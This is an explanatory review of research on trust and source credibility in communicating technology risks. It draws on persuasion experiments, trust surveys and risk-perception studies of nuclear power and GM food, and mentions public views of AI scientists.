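# Trust and credibility in communicating the risks of new technologies: what the research and the history of nuclear power and genetic engineering suggest for AI

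## What are trust and credibility, and how are they measured?

Source credibility is how believable an audience finds a speaker, whether or not what the speaker says is true. It matters most when listeners cannot check a claim themselves, as with most claims about how safe a new technology is. Few people can inspect a reactor design, a modified genome or the training of an AI system. Psychologists have studied credibility in experiments since the 1940s, and pollsters now regularly ask how much the public trusts scientists.

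### The Oppenheimer and Pravda experiment

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students at Yale University short articles on four disputed topics: whether a practicable atomic-powered submarine could yet be built, antihistamine drugs, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each topic had two sources, one that the experimenters expected students to trust and one they expected them to distrust. At the end of the submarine article, some students saw the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime work on the atomic bomb, while others saw the same text attributed to Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. Each topic also had a version for and a version against, which presented the same facts with a different emphasis so that either source could plausibly have written either version.

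The students did not know that they were taking part in an experiment on persuasion. Five days earlier they had filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, with the key questions scattered among unrelated ones. They also rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources. Oppenheimer was called trustworthy by 94 percent of them, and Pravda by 1 percent. A guest lecturer then handed out the articles as part of a supposed survey of newspaper reading. The students filled in a second questionnaire immediately afterward and a third, without warning, four weeks later. Although 223 students took part in some phase, the main results come from the 61 who attended all three sessions.

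Hovland and Weiss took the percentage of cases in which a reader moved towards the article's position and subtracted the percentage in which the reader moved away. For the submarine article, the net change was 36 percent under Oppenheimer's name and zero under Pravda's. Across all four topics, it was 23.0 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. The cinema article was an exception, with a slightly larger net change under a gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's. Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84 percent of quiz questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5 percent after a distrusted one.

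Four weeks later the advantage had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4, which left the two about level. On submarines, agreement with Oppenheimer's article fell 16 points and agreement with Pravda's rose almost 14. Psychologists call this delayed gain the "sleeper effect". Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers learn the content from any source but at first refuse to accept it from one they distrust. Over time they stop connecting the content with its source, and their refusal weakens faster than their memory of the argument. Hovland and Weiss did not expect this to happen when a speaker is so closely linked to a position that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind.

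The experiment was small, with 25 readings of the submarine article under Oppenheimer's name and 36 under Pravda's, and its subjects were students in a classroom who had little choice but to read. It also had no version of the article without a source, so the results don't show how much Oppenheimer's name added and how much Pravda's took away. Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to rejection of the distrusted source.

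### The basic terms

The Yale researchers divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Most later work divides it into expertise, integrity and benevolence. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) traces these three parts through studies of persuasion, workplaces and how children choose whom to learn from. Expertise is the speaker's perceived knowledge and skill, which some scales call competence or ability. Integrity is the speaker's perceived honesty and fairness, which for a scientist includes following the rules of research. Benevolence is the speaker's perceived concern for the audience's interests. A company's chief engineer might score very well on expertise and badly on benevolence.

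Trust is an audience's willingness to rely on a speaker or institution that it cannot fully check, which always involves some risk. Trustworthiness is whether the speaker or institution deserves that reliance. Surveys measure only perceived trustworthiness, which can be too low or too high. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, note that low trust is sometimes warranted, and give the example of unethical experiments on non-white people, which have made some populations less willing to take part in research. *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues more broadly that neither liberals' trust in science nor conservatives' distrust of it corresponds to how trustworthy science is. If that is right, a rise in trust is not necessarily an improvement.

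### Four ways of measuring

Hendriks and her colleagues designed the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory (METI) for rating a single unfamiliar expert, such as the writer of a blog post. *Reassessing the Variables Used to Measure Public Perceptions of Scientists* (Besley, Lee and Pressgrove, 2021) found that researchers define and measure concepts such as "trustworthiness", "credibility" and "fairness" inconsistently, and proposed a four-part scale for scientists. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) based 12 questions on that scale for international use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions* cover science as an institution as well as the people in it. Polling organisations usually ask only one question, and *Trends in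 US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the wording of the best-known American ones.

| Instrument | Parts | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| METI, by Hendriks and colleagues | Expertise, integrity, benevolence (14 pairs of adjectives) | "honest–dishonest", on a seven-point scale |
| Four-part scale of Besley and colleagues, as adapted by Mede and colleagues | Competence, integrity, benevolence, openness (12 questions) | From "not open to feedback" to "very open to feedback" |
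| Five-factor rubric of the Annenberg Public Policy Center | Credibility, prudence, unbiasedness, self-correction, benefit (13 questions) | "Scientists in general feel superior to others" (prudence) |
| Single-question poll, such as the Pew Research Center's | None | Confidence in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public" |

Hendriks and colleagues tested whether readers keep the three parts of the METI separate. They showed 137 people, mostly young and well-educated Germans, a blog post on neurology and six descriptions of possible authors. A medical student who had completed three semesters scored 3.80 out of 7 for expertise, against 6.37 for an internationally known professor. Their integrity scores were much closer, at 4.62 and 4.99, so a lack of training barely affected judgements of honesty. Doubts about honesty did affect judgements of skill. A neurologist whose colleagues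 had reported him for withholding contrary findings scored only 2.40 on integrity, and readers also rated his expertise at 4.75, against 5.90 for a neurologist who had pledged to publish all his data. Integrity and benevolence were harder to separate, because readers who rated an author high on one usually rated him high on the other.

Besley and colleagues' scale adds openness, meaning a willingness to listen. Mede and colleagues preferred this scale to the METI because it includes openness, and the public increasingly expects scientists to join in dialogue as well as lecture.

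The Annenberg rubric is broader still. Its credibility factor combines competence and trustworthiness with value similarity, the audience's sense that a speaker shares their goals. Other items concern the effects of science, such as the statement that science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". A respondent who admires researchers but fears their inventions will therefore score lower on it than on the METI. This makes the rubric useful for studying a new technology, but a low total has to be broken down by item to tell whether respondents distrust the researchers.

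Single questions are cheap to ask, and pollsters have repeated some of them for decades, so they show trends and allow comparison with other groups such as journalists or the military. They are also imprecise. Pew's wording leans towards benevolence, because it mentions the public's interests, while the question in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, is about confidence in the people running the scientific community. *What are you assessing when you measure "trust" in scientists* (Besley and Tiffany, 2023) uses three public datasets to examine which components of trustworthiness such questions capture. According to a summary of that work, SciCommBites' *In science, we trust… but what exactly is trust?*, they capture some aspects, and in at least one dataset the pattern varies by topic.

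High confidence in scientists on one survey question can hide less favourable views on others. Lupia and colleagues report a February 2023 survey of 1,638 American adults in which 84 percent were very or somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their field. Yet 70 percent thought that scientists would probably not publish a finding that ran against the interests of the organisation behind the study. Although 81 percent agreed that scientists are competent, only 42 percent agreed that scientists "share my values", and most of the rest neither agreed nor disagreed.

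### Competent but cold

The psychologists Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences about science topics*, approached trust through research on first impressions. People decide quickly whether a stranger is on their side, and then whether the stranger is competent to act on those intentions. The first judgement is about warmth, which is a person's perceived friendliness and good intent, separate from competence. COMPASS's *Is cold but competent a problem in science communication* explains that warmth is not quite the same as likeability.

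Americans rated scientists high on competence and low on warmth. ZME Science (2014) reported that teachers and nurses scored highest on warmth, and that people thought lawyers competent but did not trust them. Fiske also found that many people suspect scientists of having an agenda, such as winning more research money, hurting corporations or showing their superiority. "People do believe we have the knowledge," Fiske said in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative*. "Our intentions are not necessarily trusted."

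"Cold" is probably too strong a word for how most people see scientists. In the 2023 American survey, 68 percent agreed that scientists care about the well-being of others and only 8 percent disagreed. Scientists score lower on warmth than nurses do, and lower than they themselves score on competence, but this doesn't amount to general hostility. Researchers have not settled whether competence or warmth matters more to trust. Seyd and colleagues (2024) report that when people explain in their own words why they trust scientists, they mention expertise first, but some statistical studies link trust at least as closely to a belief that scientists care about the public interest.

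### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

The largest recent survey on the subject gives much the same ranking. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people with the 12-question scale between November 2022 and August 2023, in countries with 79 percent of the world's population. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was not low overall in any country.

| Dimension | Average (1 to 5) | Example from the answers |
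|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78 percent think scientists qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57 percent think most scientists honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56 percent think most scientists concerned about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42 percent think scientists pay attention to others' views |

Openness, which the METI does not measure, scored lowest. Only 11 percent gave a negative answer on honesty and 15 percent on concern, while about three in ten chose the midpoint. Many people seem to have no firm view of scientists' motives.

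The comparisons between countries are less reliable than the overall results. The same four-part structure appeared everywhere, but statistical checks could not show that a given score means the same thing in every language. The sample also overrepresented educated people in countries such as India and Nigeria, where the researchers used an online questionnaire in English. The questions were about scientists in general, not those who work on a contested technology.

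Many of the experiments in later sections report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In this survey, overall trust averaged 3.62 with a standard deviation of 0.70, so a way of speaking that had a small effect would raise average trust by 0.14 of a point, to 3.76, and a medium effect would raise it by 0.35. The gap between competence and openness, 0.69 of a point, is a *d* of nearly 0.9.

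### The deficit model

People who know more science tend to view it a little more favourably, but the link is weak. It therefore gives only limited support to what critics call the deficit model, the assumption, long held by many scientists and officials, that the public opposes a technology because it lacks information and that more information will win it over. Cologna and colleagues found no credible evidence that trust in scientists is higher in countries with better science literacy scores or more public spending on education. Within countries, people with a university education trusted scientists only very slightly more than others did, and in most of the countries there was little or no sign of any difference.

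Hovland and Weiss had already found some experimental evidence against the model, though they did not present it that way. Their students learned the same facts from trusted and distrusted sources but changed their opinions to different degrees, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference. On some contested subjects, better-educated people on opposing sides hold views further apart than less-educated people do.

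Geah Pressgrove, who co-developed the four-part scale, criticised "dumping volumes of information" on an audience in *Boosting public trust in scientists hangs on communications methods* (2020), and said that many science communicators still check only whether people have gained knowledge. Fiske similarly told ZME Science that "the public's issue with science is not necessarily ignorance." Researchers who accept this have turned to studying how audiences judge the speaker's motives and values, and whether the speaker listens. Audiences still need facts, but they have to accept them as well as learn them.

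### Trusting, believing and supporting

Trust in a speaker, belief in a claim and support for a policy are different outcomes, and measuring one does not measure the others. The questionnaire of Mede and colleagues has separate questions on how much people trust climate scientists in their country, whether they think climate change has made heatwaves and floods worse, and whether they support measures such as higher carbon taxes. Someone can, without contradiction, trust the scientists, accept that heatwaves are worse and reject the tax because of its cost.

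The 1951 experiment shows that the first two are only loosely related. Four in five students rated a government planning bulletin trustworthy, but among the few who read its article on the steel shortage and did not already share its view, only 23 percent thought the conclusion justified. The students' ratings of the sources did not change significantly after the reading, yet a month later more of them agreed with what Pravda had supposedly written.

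Policy support is an even less direct measure of trust, because it also depends on costs, politics and who would carry out the policy. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) tested how well the Annenberg rubric and political ideology together predicted Americans' support for federal research funding. In 2025 they accounted for about 46 percent of the variation in support for funding science in general, but only about 20 percent for AI science. AI scientists also scored lower on the rubric than scientists in general. Among people who rated scientists equally highly, liberals were more willing than conservatives to fund science in general.

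## Why do people lean on trust when they judge a new technology?

People who cannot inspect a reactor or a genetically modified crop can still form an opinion of those in charge of it. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why this opinion might shape people's view of the technology. Others argue that the effect is mostly the reverse, and that people trust regulators because they already like the technology.

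### Trust in place of knowledge

The best-known explanation is substitution. People who know too little to judge how dangerous a technology is ask themselves an easier question, whether the people managing it seem reliable. If they do, the technology seems safer. People who already know the hazard can judge it directly. If this explanation is right, trust should go with lower perceived risk only for unfamiliar hazards.

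Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 participants to rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities responsible. For hazards that participants knew little about, greater trust correlated strongly with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit. For hazards they knew well, the correlations were not significant.

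A much larger repeat of the study gave a different result. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024), Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues put almost the same questions to 1,070 people, some of them Americans recruited online and the rest students in Germany and the Netherlands. They kept the original 25 hazards, added eight, and registered the main analysis in advance. People who trusted the authorities more did see less risk, but the correlation was only –0.22, where 0 means no relation and –1 a perfect inverse one. A lack of knowledge did not strengthen the link. For each extra standard deviation of trust, perceived risk was 0.15 standard deviations lower where people felt they knew little and 0.18 lower where they felt they knew a lot. The difference is tiny, and in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Knowledge made no significant difference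 to the link between trust and perceived benefit.

Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small student sample, or that people relied more on authorities before the internet gave them other places to look. They also explored whether people lean on trust when they lack control over a hazard. The link between trust and perceived risk was slightly stronger among people who felt they had little control (–0.13 against –0.10), and the gap was wider for hazards they met often. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative and needs further testing. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (2026) still presents trust as a cue for people without technical knowledge, though it adds that trust matters most when someone else controls the exposure.

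Most of this research concerns trust in authorities who manage a hazard and usually want to reassure people. Trust in someone who issues a warning can increase fear instead of reducing it. Pauer and colleagues point out that for some hazards, people who trust the authorities see more risk because they believe the authorities' warnings.

### Attention and settled opinions

Listening to an argument takes effort, and people don't make that effort for every message. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a theory on this, the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking an argument through. Listeners who are willing and able to do so take what the theory calls the central route, and are persuaded by the quality of the arguments. Others take the peripheral route and go by something simpler, such as the speaker's credentials.

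Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. The experimenters varied three things:

- **Relevance:** the change might come the next year, or in ten years, long after these students had left.
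- **Source:** the recording drew on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, or on one by a class at a local high school.
- **Arguments:** the case rested on statistics and other data, or on quotations and personal opinion.

The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher scores are more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged –0.18.

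| When the exam might start | Arguments | Expert source | High-school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | –0.38 | –0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | –0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | –0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments raised the average by about 1.1 points and an expert source by only 0.1. Among the other students, an expert source raised it by about 0.7 and strong arguments by about 0.3. Students who heard strong arguments also rated the speaker's qualifications higher, at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The source made a smaller difference to this rating, which was 6.8 for the commission and 5.7 for the school class.

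Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern with likeability instead of expertise. Students with little at stake responded to how likeable the speaker was, while those with more at stake responded to the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can count arguments without thinking about them, so they varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number constant.

The effect of a source's credibility may depend more on whether the audience already has an opinion than on whether it is paying attention. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 data sets from 18 reports, including the 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss. Each study compared a credible source with a discredited one and measured attitudes after the message and again about two weeks later, on average. Overall, the credible source had an advantage of *d*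 = 0.35 at first and 0.21 later, but the figures varied a good deal with the audience.

| Audience | Advantage at first (*d*) | Advantage later (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion yet, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion yet, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people who already had an opinion, the source's influence did not reliably depend on how much they knew or how relevant the topic was to them. The Missouri pattern may therefore not extend to people who have made up their minds. Among people without an opinion, the source's advantage was large but faded quickly, though more slowly when they had heard the message more than once. Messages with no named source lost hardly any of their effect.

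Unlike the survey of 33 hazards, these results give the substitution idea some support. That survey contained few new topics, since most people have at least some opinion about microwave ovens, smoking or nuclear power. Asteroid impacts, one of the more remote topics, did show the pattern that Siegrist and Cvetkovich had reported. A newly announced technology is closer to the top row of the table, which suggests that the speaker's identity matters most before public opinion has formed. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Kumkale and colleagues had to judge from each study's topic whether its audience was likely to hold an opinion. The comparison with discredited sources also doesn't show how much an expert gains over an unknown speaker.

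### Dread and unfamiliarity

People's fears also depend on the hazard itself. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate long lists of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, whether exposure was voluntary and how many people a single accident could kill. *Exploring the Determinants of Perceived Risk of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS)* describes this method as a way to produce "cognitive maps" of how people see risks.

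In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that two broad factors accounted for most of the differences among 81 hazards. The first, "dread risk", is high for hazards that people feel they cannot control, that could cause a catastrophe, that have fatal consequences, or that put some people at risk while others get the benefit. The second, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted the government to regulate it.

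In an early comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year. Lay people could often estimate deaths reasonably well too, but they meant more than deaths by "risk". An expert who responds to a worry about catastrophe with a yearly death rate therefore doesn't address that worry.

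The averages in Pauer and colleagues' survey suggest that unfamiliarity alone is not enough to frighten people. On seven-point scales, participants rated their knowledge of biotechnology at 3.15 and of nuclear power at 4.11. Yet they rated biotechnology as less risky, at 3.16 against 4.57 for nuclear power, and had somewhat more confidence in biotechnology's regulators.

Trust matters more when people dread a technology, because many sources of dread involve depending on other people. A cyclist can slow down or wear a helmet, but someone living near a reactor can do little except rely on its operators and inspectors, so the danger depends partly on their competence and motives. Slovic also argued that when a dreaded and poorly understood technology has an accident, even one that harms few people, the public may take it as a signal that the managers have lost control and that worse could follow.

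### Shared values and past performance

If people rely on trust, they need some way to decide whom to trust, and most cannot assess a regulator's technical skill. In the 1990s, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people go by value similarity. A person decides what matters most in the case at hand, such as cheap electricity or children's health, and trusts an institution that seems to have the same priorities. The person then tends to see more benefit and less risk in what that institution manages.

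Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth tested this chain in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000), which surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The model fitted their answers well on all three topics. If the theory is right, a scientist can be honest and highly skilled and still not be trusted by people who think scientists have different priorities from their own. The 2023 American survey found such a gap between scientists' perceived competence and their perceived values.

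Earle and Michael Siegrist later separated trust from confidence. They define trust as resting on shared values and intentions, and confidence as an expectation, based on past performance, that things will go as they have before. Airline passengers can have confidence in an airline because its planes have landed safely for years, without thinking about the company's values. A new technology has no such record, so people have to rely on shared values instead. Earle and Siegrist also argue that values affect how people interpret a record once it exists. Someone who distrusts an operator, for example, might attribute ten years without an accident to luck rather than good management.

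The distinction is harder to draw in a questionnaire than in theory. Pauer and colleagues note that earlier research found judgements of competence and morality so closely correlated that the statistical differences between them were marginal. They asked separately about confidence in the authorities and about the authorities' motivation to prevent harm, and their data did not support the substitution theory with either measure.

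### Does trust cause acceptance?

A survey that measures trust and perceived risk at the same time cannot show which came first. Someone who already dislikes genetically modified (GM) food may distrust officials because they approve it.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of British survey data on GM food to compare two accounts of trust. In the causal chain account, trust in regulators shapes how much risk and benefit people see, which determines whether they accept the food. In the associationist account, people start with a general feeling for or against GM food, and their answers about risk, benefit and regulators all reflect that feeling. The results favoured the associationist account, because general feeling, which psychologists call affect, explained much of what the answers had in common. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust was more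 an indicator of acceptance than a cause of it.

Their argument also offers another explanation for the Zürich survey's results. Students who saw more risk in a technology generally saw less benefit, and this link weakened once the researchers took trust into account. The researchers inferred that trust influenced both judgements. But students who simply liked nuclear power would probably have given favourable answers about its risks, benefits and managers, which would have produced the same pattern.

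The British data don't settle the matter either, since they too come from surveys. A general feeling against GM food could itself have grown out of earlier distrust, for instance of a government that had handled a previous food scare badly. Four kinds of evidence would help to separate cause from consequence:

- **An experiment that changes trust.** Participants read about an invented regulator with a good or a bad record, and then judge a technology they have never heard of. If the record alters their acceptance of the technology, trust can be a cause.
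- **An experiment that changes the attitude.** Some participants read about a benefit of the technology, with no mention of its regulator. If their trust in the regulator then rises, trust is partly an expression of how they feel about the technology.
- **Repeated interviews with the same people.** Among those who began with the same attitude, researchers can see whether a change in trust comes before a change in acceptance or after it.
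- **An unrelated scandal.** If a regulator loses public trust over something like fraudulent expenses, a fall in support for the technology it oversees would be hard to blame on the technology.

Some evidence suggests that trust shapes how people judge a technology, but it is not decisive. Pauer and colleagues cite a study by Visschers and Siegrist in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, predicted how people responded afterward. The accident cannot have created that earlier trust, but an older attitude to nuclear power could explain both the trust and the response. The persuasion experiments that Kumkale and colleagues collected show that a credible source changes opinions, especially new ones. But those experiments changed the named source of a message, not people's trust in the institution that runs or regulates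 a technology.

Trust in people and institutions may also account for only a small part of perceived risk. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of GM food in China, attributes this argument to the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg. Research on a referendum about a nuclear waste repository in Storuman, Sweden, had found that the public can reject a proposal even where such trust exists. Sjöberg's explanation was that people may trust the experts but doubt that science has discovered all the harmful effects. He called belief in the science itself "epistemic trust", and later studies found it more closely related to perceived risk than trust in institutions was.

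Siegrist's (2021) review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. Siegrist also found that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and called for more experiments. The existing evidence fits a process in which people with no opinion of a new technology take one partly from whoever they trust, then increasingly decide whom to trust based on that opinion. Nobody has yet shown this by following one technology from its announcement to a settled public view.

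### Is trust easier to destroy than to build?

In 1993 Slovic argued that trust is fragile because it takes a long time to build and a single mishap or mistake can destroy it. He called this the asymmetry principle. For evidence, he asked college students to imagine living near a large nuclear power plant. They rated how strongly each of 45 invented news events about the plant, some good and some bad, would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news had a much stronger effect. The only good news with a substantial impact was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant down.

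Slovic gave several reasons for the difference. Bad news usually arrives as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while safe operation consists of many days on which nothing happens. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more believable. Distrust then persists because people who distrust an institution avoid contact with it and put the worst interpretation on its later actions.

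The experiment had weaknesses. Students were predicting on paper how they would react to events, and people are not always good at that. No common scale exists for matching good news with bad, so some of the difference may have come from the choice of events. Many of the students may also have disliked nuclear power already, which would have made them readier to believe bad news about it.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, examined this last possibility in a survey of 396 people in Britain about GM food. Overall, bad news again had more effect than good news. But people with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events in line with those views. Since more of the British public was against it than for it, this alone would make bad news look stronger. Even so, bad news still had more effect than good news among people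 with intermediate attitudes.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, also found evidence that both people's initial trust and the type of news mattered. In 2005, White and Eiser found that the asymmetry between the effects of bad and good news on trust was weaker when the information was vague and when people thought the hazard was less dangerous.

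Slovic's principle therefore holds in a narrower form. Bad news damages trust most among undecided people, and when the news is specific and the hazard seems serious. Committed supporters are harder to put off than he suggested, and no kind of news easily wins over committed opponents. Ratings of imaginary events cannot show how long the damage lasts.

In the British survey, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that the most important conditions for keeping trust in the regulation of GM crops were product labels, public consultation, legal liability for companies that cause damage, and a test that can detect GM produce. Most of these give people some way to check on the industry or hold it to account, so they have to take less on trust. The board with the power to close the plant, Slovic's one effective piece of good news, does the same.

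## Does a relatable communicator win more trust than an expert one?

Fiske and Dupree found that Americans respect scientists for their competence but are less sure of their intentions. Scientists are therefore often advised to show their faces, talk about themselves and admit what they don't know. Experiments suggest that this can make people warm to a scientist a little, usually without making the scientist seem less competent, but that it does much less to make people believe the research.

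A communicator can be "relatable" in at least four ways. Personal disclosure means telling the audience about one's own life, such as having the illness one studies. A friendly manner includes smiling, joking and being modest. Similarity means sharing something with the audience, such as a background, a political party or a set of values. Plain language is wording that a non-specialist can follow. These don't always go together. For example, a nuclear engineer can explain a cooling system in everyday words without revealing anything personal.

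### Friendly faces

The largest experiment on friendly manner, *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists* (Jarreau, Cancellare and colleagues, 2019), showed 1,620 American adults seven Instagram posts each. Some people saw photos of laboratory or field equipment, with captions that gave the scientists' first names, either all male or all female. Others saw the same scenes with a smiling male or female scientist in the picture. A control group saw posts unrelated to science.

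| Average rating | Equipment only, male names | Equipment only, female names | Selfies of men | Selfies of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth of these scientists (1 to 5) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Competence of these scientists (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.64 |
| Trust in these scientists (1 to 7) | 5.16 | 5.31 | 5.47 | 5.63 |
| Warmth of scientists in general (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.33 | 3.40 | 3.52 |

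Selfies made the scientists seem much warmer but hardly changed how competent they seemed. Trust rose less than warmth, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. After only a few minutes of browsing, viewers of selfies also rated scientists in general as slightly warmer.

The comparison favors the selfies, however, because people who saw only equipment had to guess how warm an unseen photographer was. Part of the gap may therefore come from showing any face at all, and the experiment had no photos of unsmiling scientists to test this. Once Jarreau and colleagues took account of how attractive viewers found each scientist, the women were no longer rated significantly warmer than the men, although selfies still did better than photos of equipment.

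### A personal stake in the subject

An audience can see a personal connection to a topic as a source of knowledge or of bias. Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021), in *When research is me-search*, tested this with an invented researcher, Dr. Lohr, who wanted funding to study how people react to queer colleagues at work. One group read a statement in which Lohr identified as homosexual and personally affected by the research. The other group read that Lohr was neither. The 314 German readers were mostly students, and about three-quarters were women. They rated Lohr on a six-point version of the METI and said how credible they expected Lohr's findings to be.

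Average trust was 4.92 when Lohr was personally affected and 4.66 when Lohr was not. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.78 within each group, so the difference of 0.26 is an effect size of *d* = 0.33.

A randomly chosen reader of the personally affected researcher would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. This assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution. The chance is then Φ(*d*/√2), here Φ(0.23), where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value and the √2 accounts for variation in both readers' ratings. The study's margin of error, *d* = 0.11 to 0.56, corresponds to chances of about 53 to 65 percent.

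Readers did not expect more credible findings from the scientist they trusted more. The expected credibility of Lohr's findings was 4.15 in one group and 4.04 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*d* = 0.12).

These averages also combined different reactions. Readers with favourable attitudes to LGBTQ issues trusted Lohr more when Lohr was personally affected, while less favourable readers did not. A second experiment, with 307 people, changed the topic to attitudes to vegans and presented Lohr as a vegan or a non-vegan. This time disclosure had no effect on average trust, because the two sides' reactions cancelled out. The table gives the approximate gap, in standard deviations, that the regression results imply for readers well above or well below the average attitude. A positive number means the personally affected researcher did better.

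| Topic and readers' attitude | Trust in the researcher | Expected credibility of findings |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ issues, more favourable | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| LGBTQ issues, less favourable | –0.1 (not significant) | –0.4 |
| Veganism, more favourable | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Veganism, less favourable | –0.4 | –0.6 |

The first sample was so sympathetic to LGBTQ people that even its "less favourable" readers were slightly above the middle of the attitude scale. In the vegan experiment, the less favourable readers were below the middle, which may be why disclosure clearly damaged trust only there. Disclosure also made those readers more critical of the whole field of research on veganism. The pattern held after Altenmüller and colleagues controlled for whether readers were vegan, so it did not depend on belonging to the same group as the researcher.

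Participants in the vegan experiment could also comment in their own words on researchers with a personal stake. Of those who did, 48 percent were negative and 17 percent positive, and the most common worry was bias. Yet average ratings were no lower for a researcher who disclosed a stake. People therefore seem to judge disclosure more harshly in general than they judge a particular person who discloses.

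Both versions of Lohr disclosed something personal, since the unaffected researcher also mentioned, at least by implication, being heterosexual or eating meat. The experiments therefore compare two disclosures and don't show how a researcher who disclosed nothing personal would have fared.

### Telling the story in the first person

Other researchers have tested personal narrative on less divisive topics. Saffran, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication*, gave 432 Americans a short report on how people domesticated plants. They defined authenticity as the impression that a scientist is an individual with their own history and values, and that the message fits those values. One group read the report in conventional academic style and another in the first person. The remaining groups read first-person versions in which the scientist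 also explained how they became interested in the subject, admitted an earlier mistake, or said that later discoveries might change the findings.

Changing to the first person raised readers' sense of connection with the scientist from 3.93 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. Adding the story of how the scientist became interested gave 4.20. Saffran and colleagues recommend the story because it was the only version that also significantly raised perceived integrity, from 3.12 to 3.45. But the simple first-person version also averaged 3.45 for integrity, and only slightly different adjustments made one result significant and the other not. The safest conclusion is that writing "I" helped a little. Neither admission of fallibility produced a significant gain.

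First-person speech can also work as a credential. For *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals* (2021), Ruzi, Lee and Smith made five versions of a short video about the fictional discovery of an ant species and showed one to each of 515 people. In four versions, a man or a woman presented the discovery either as their own work or as that of other researchers. The fifth had on-screen text and no presenter. Apart from the presenter's title of "Dr.", the spoken versions differed in only 14 places, where "I" or "my" replaced a mention of scientists or researchers.

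Viewers rated the expertise of the scientist who made the discovery at 6.04 out of 7, against 5.67 for the outside presenter. The gap in trustworthiness was smaller, at 5.81 against 5.61, and not significant. Saying "I discovered this ant" is personal, but it also shows that the speaker knows the subject first-hand, and the ratings suggest that viewers responded mainly to that knowledge. The scientist's version did make people more prominent in the story, with 42 percent of its viewers mentioning a person when they described the video, compared with 33 percent for the outside presenter and 25 percent for the text.

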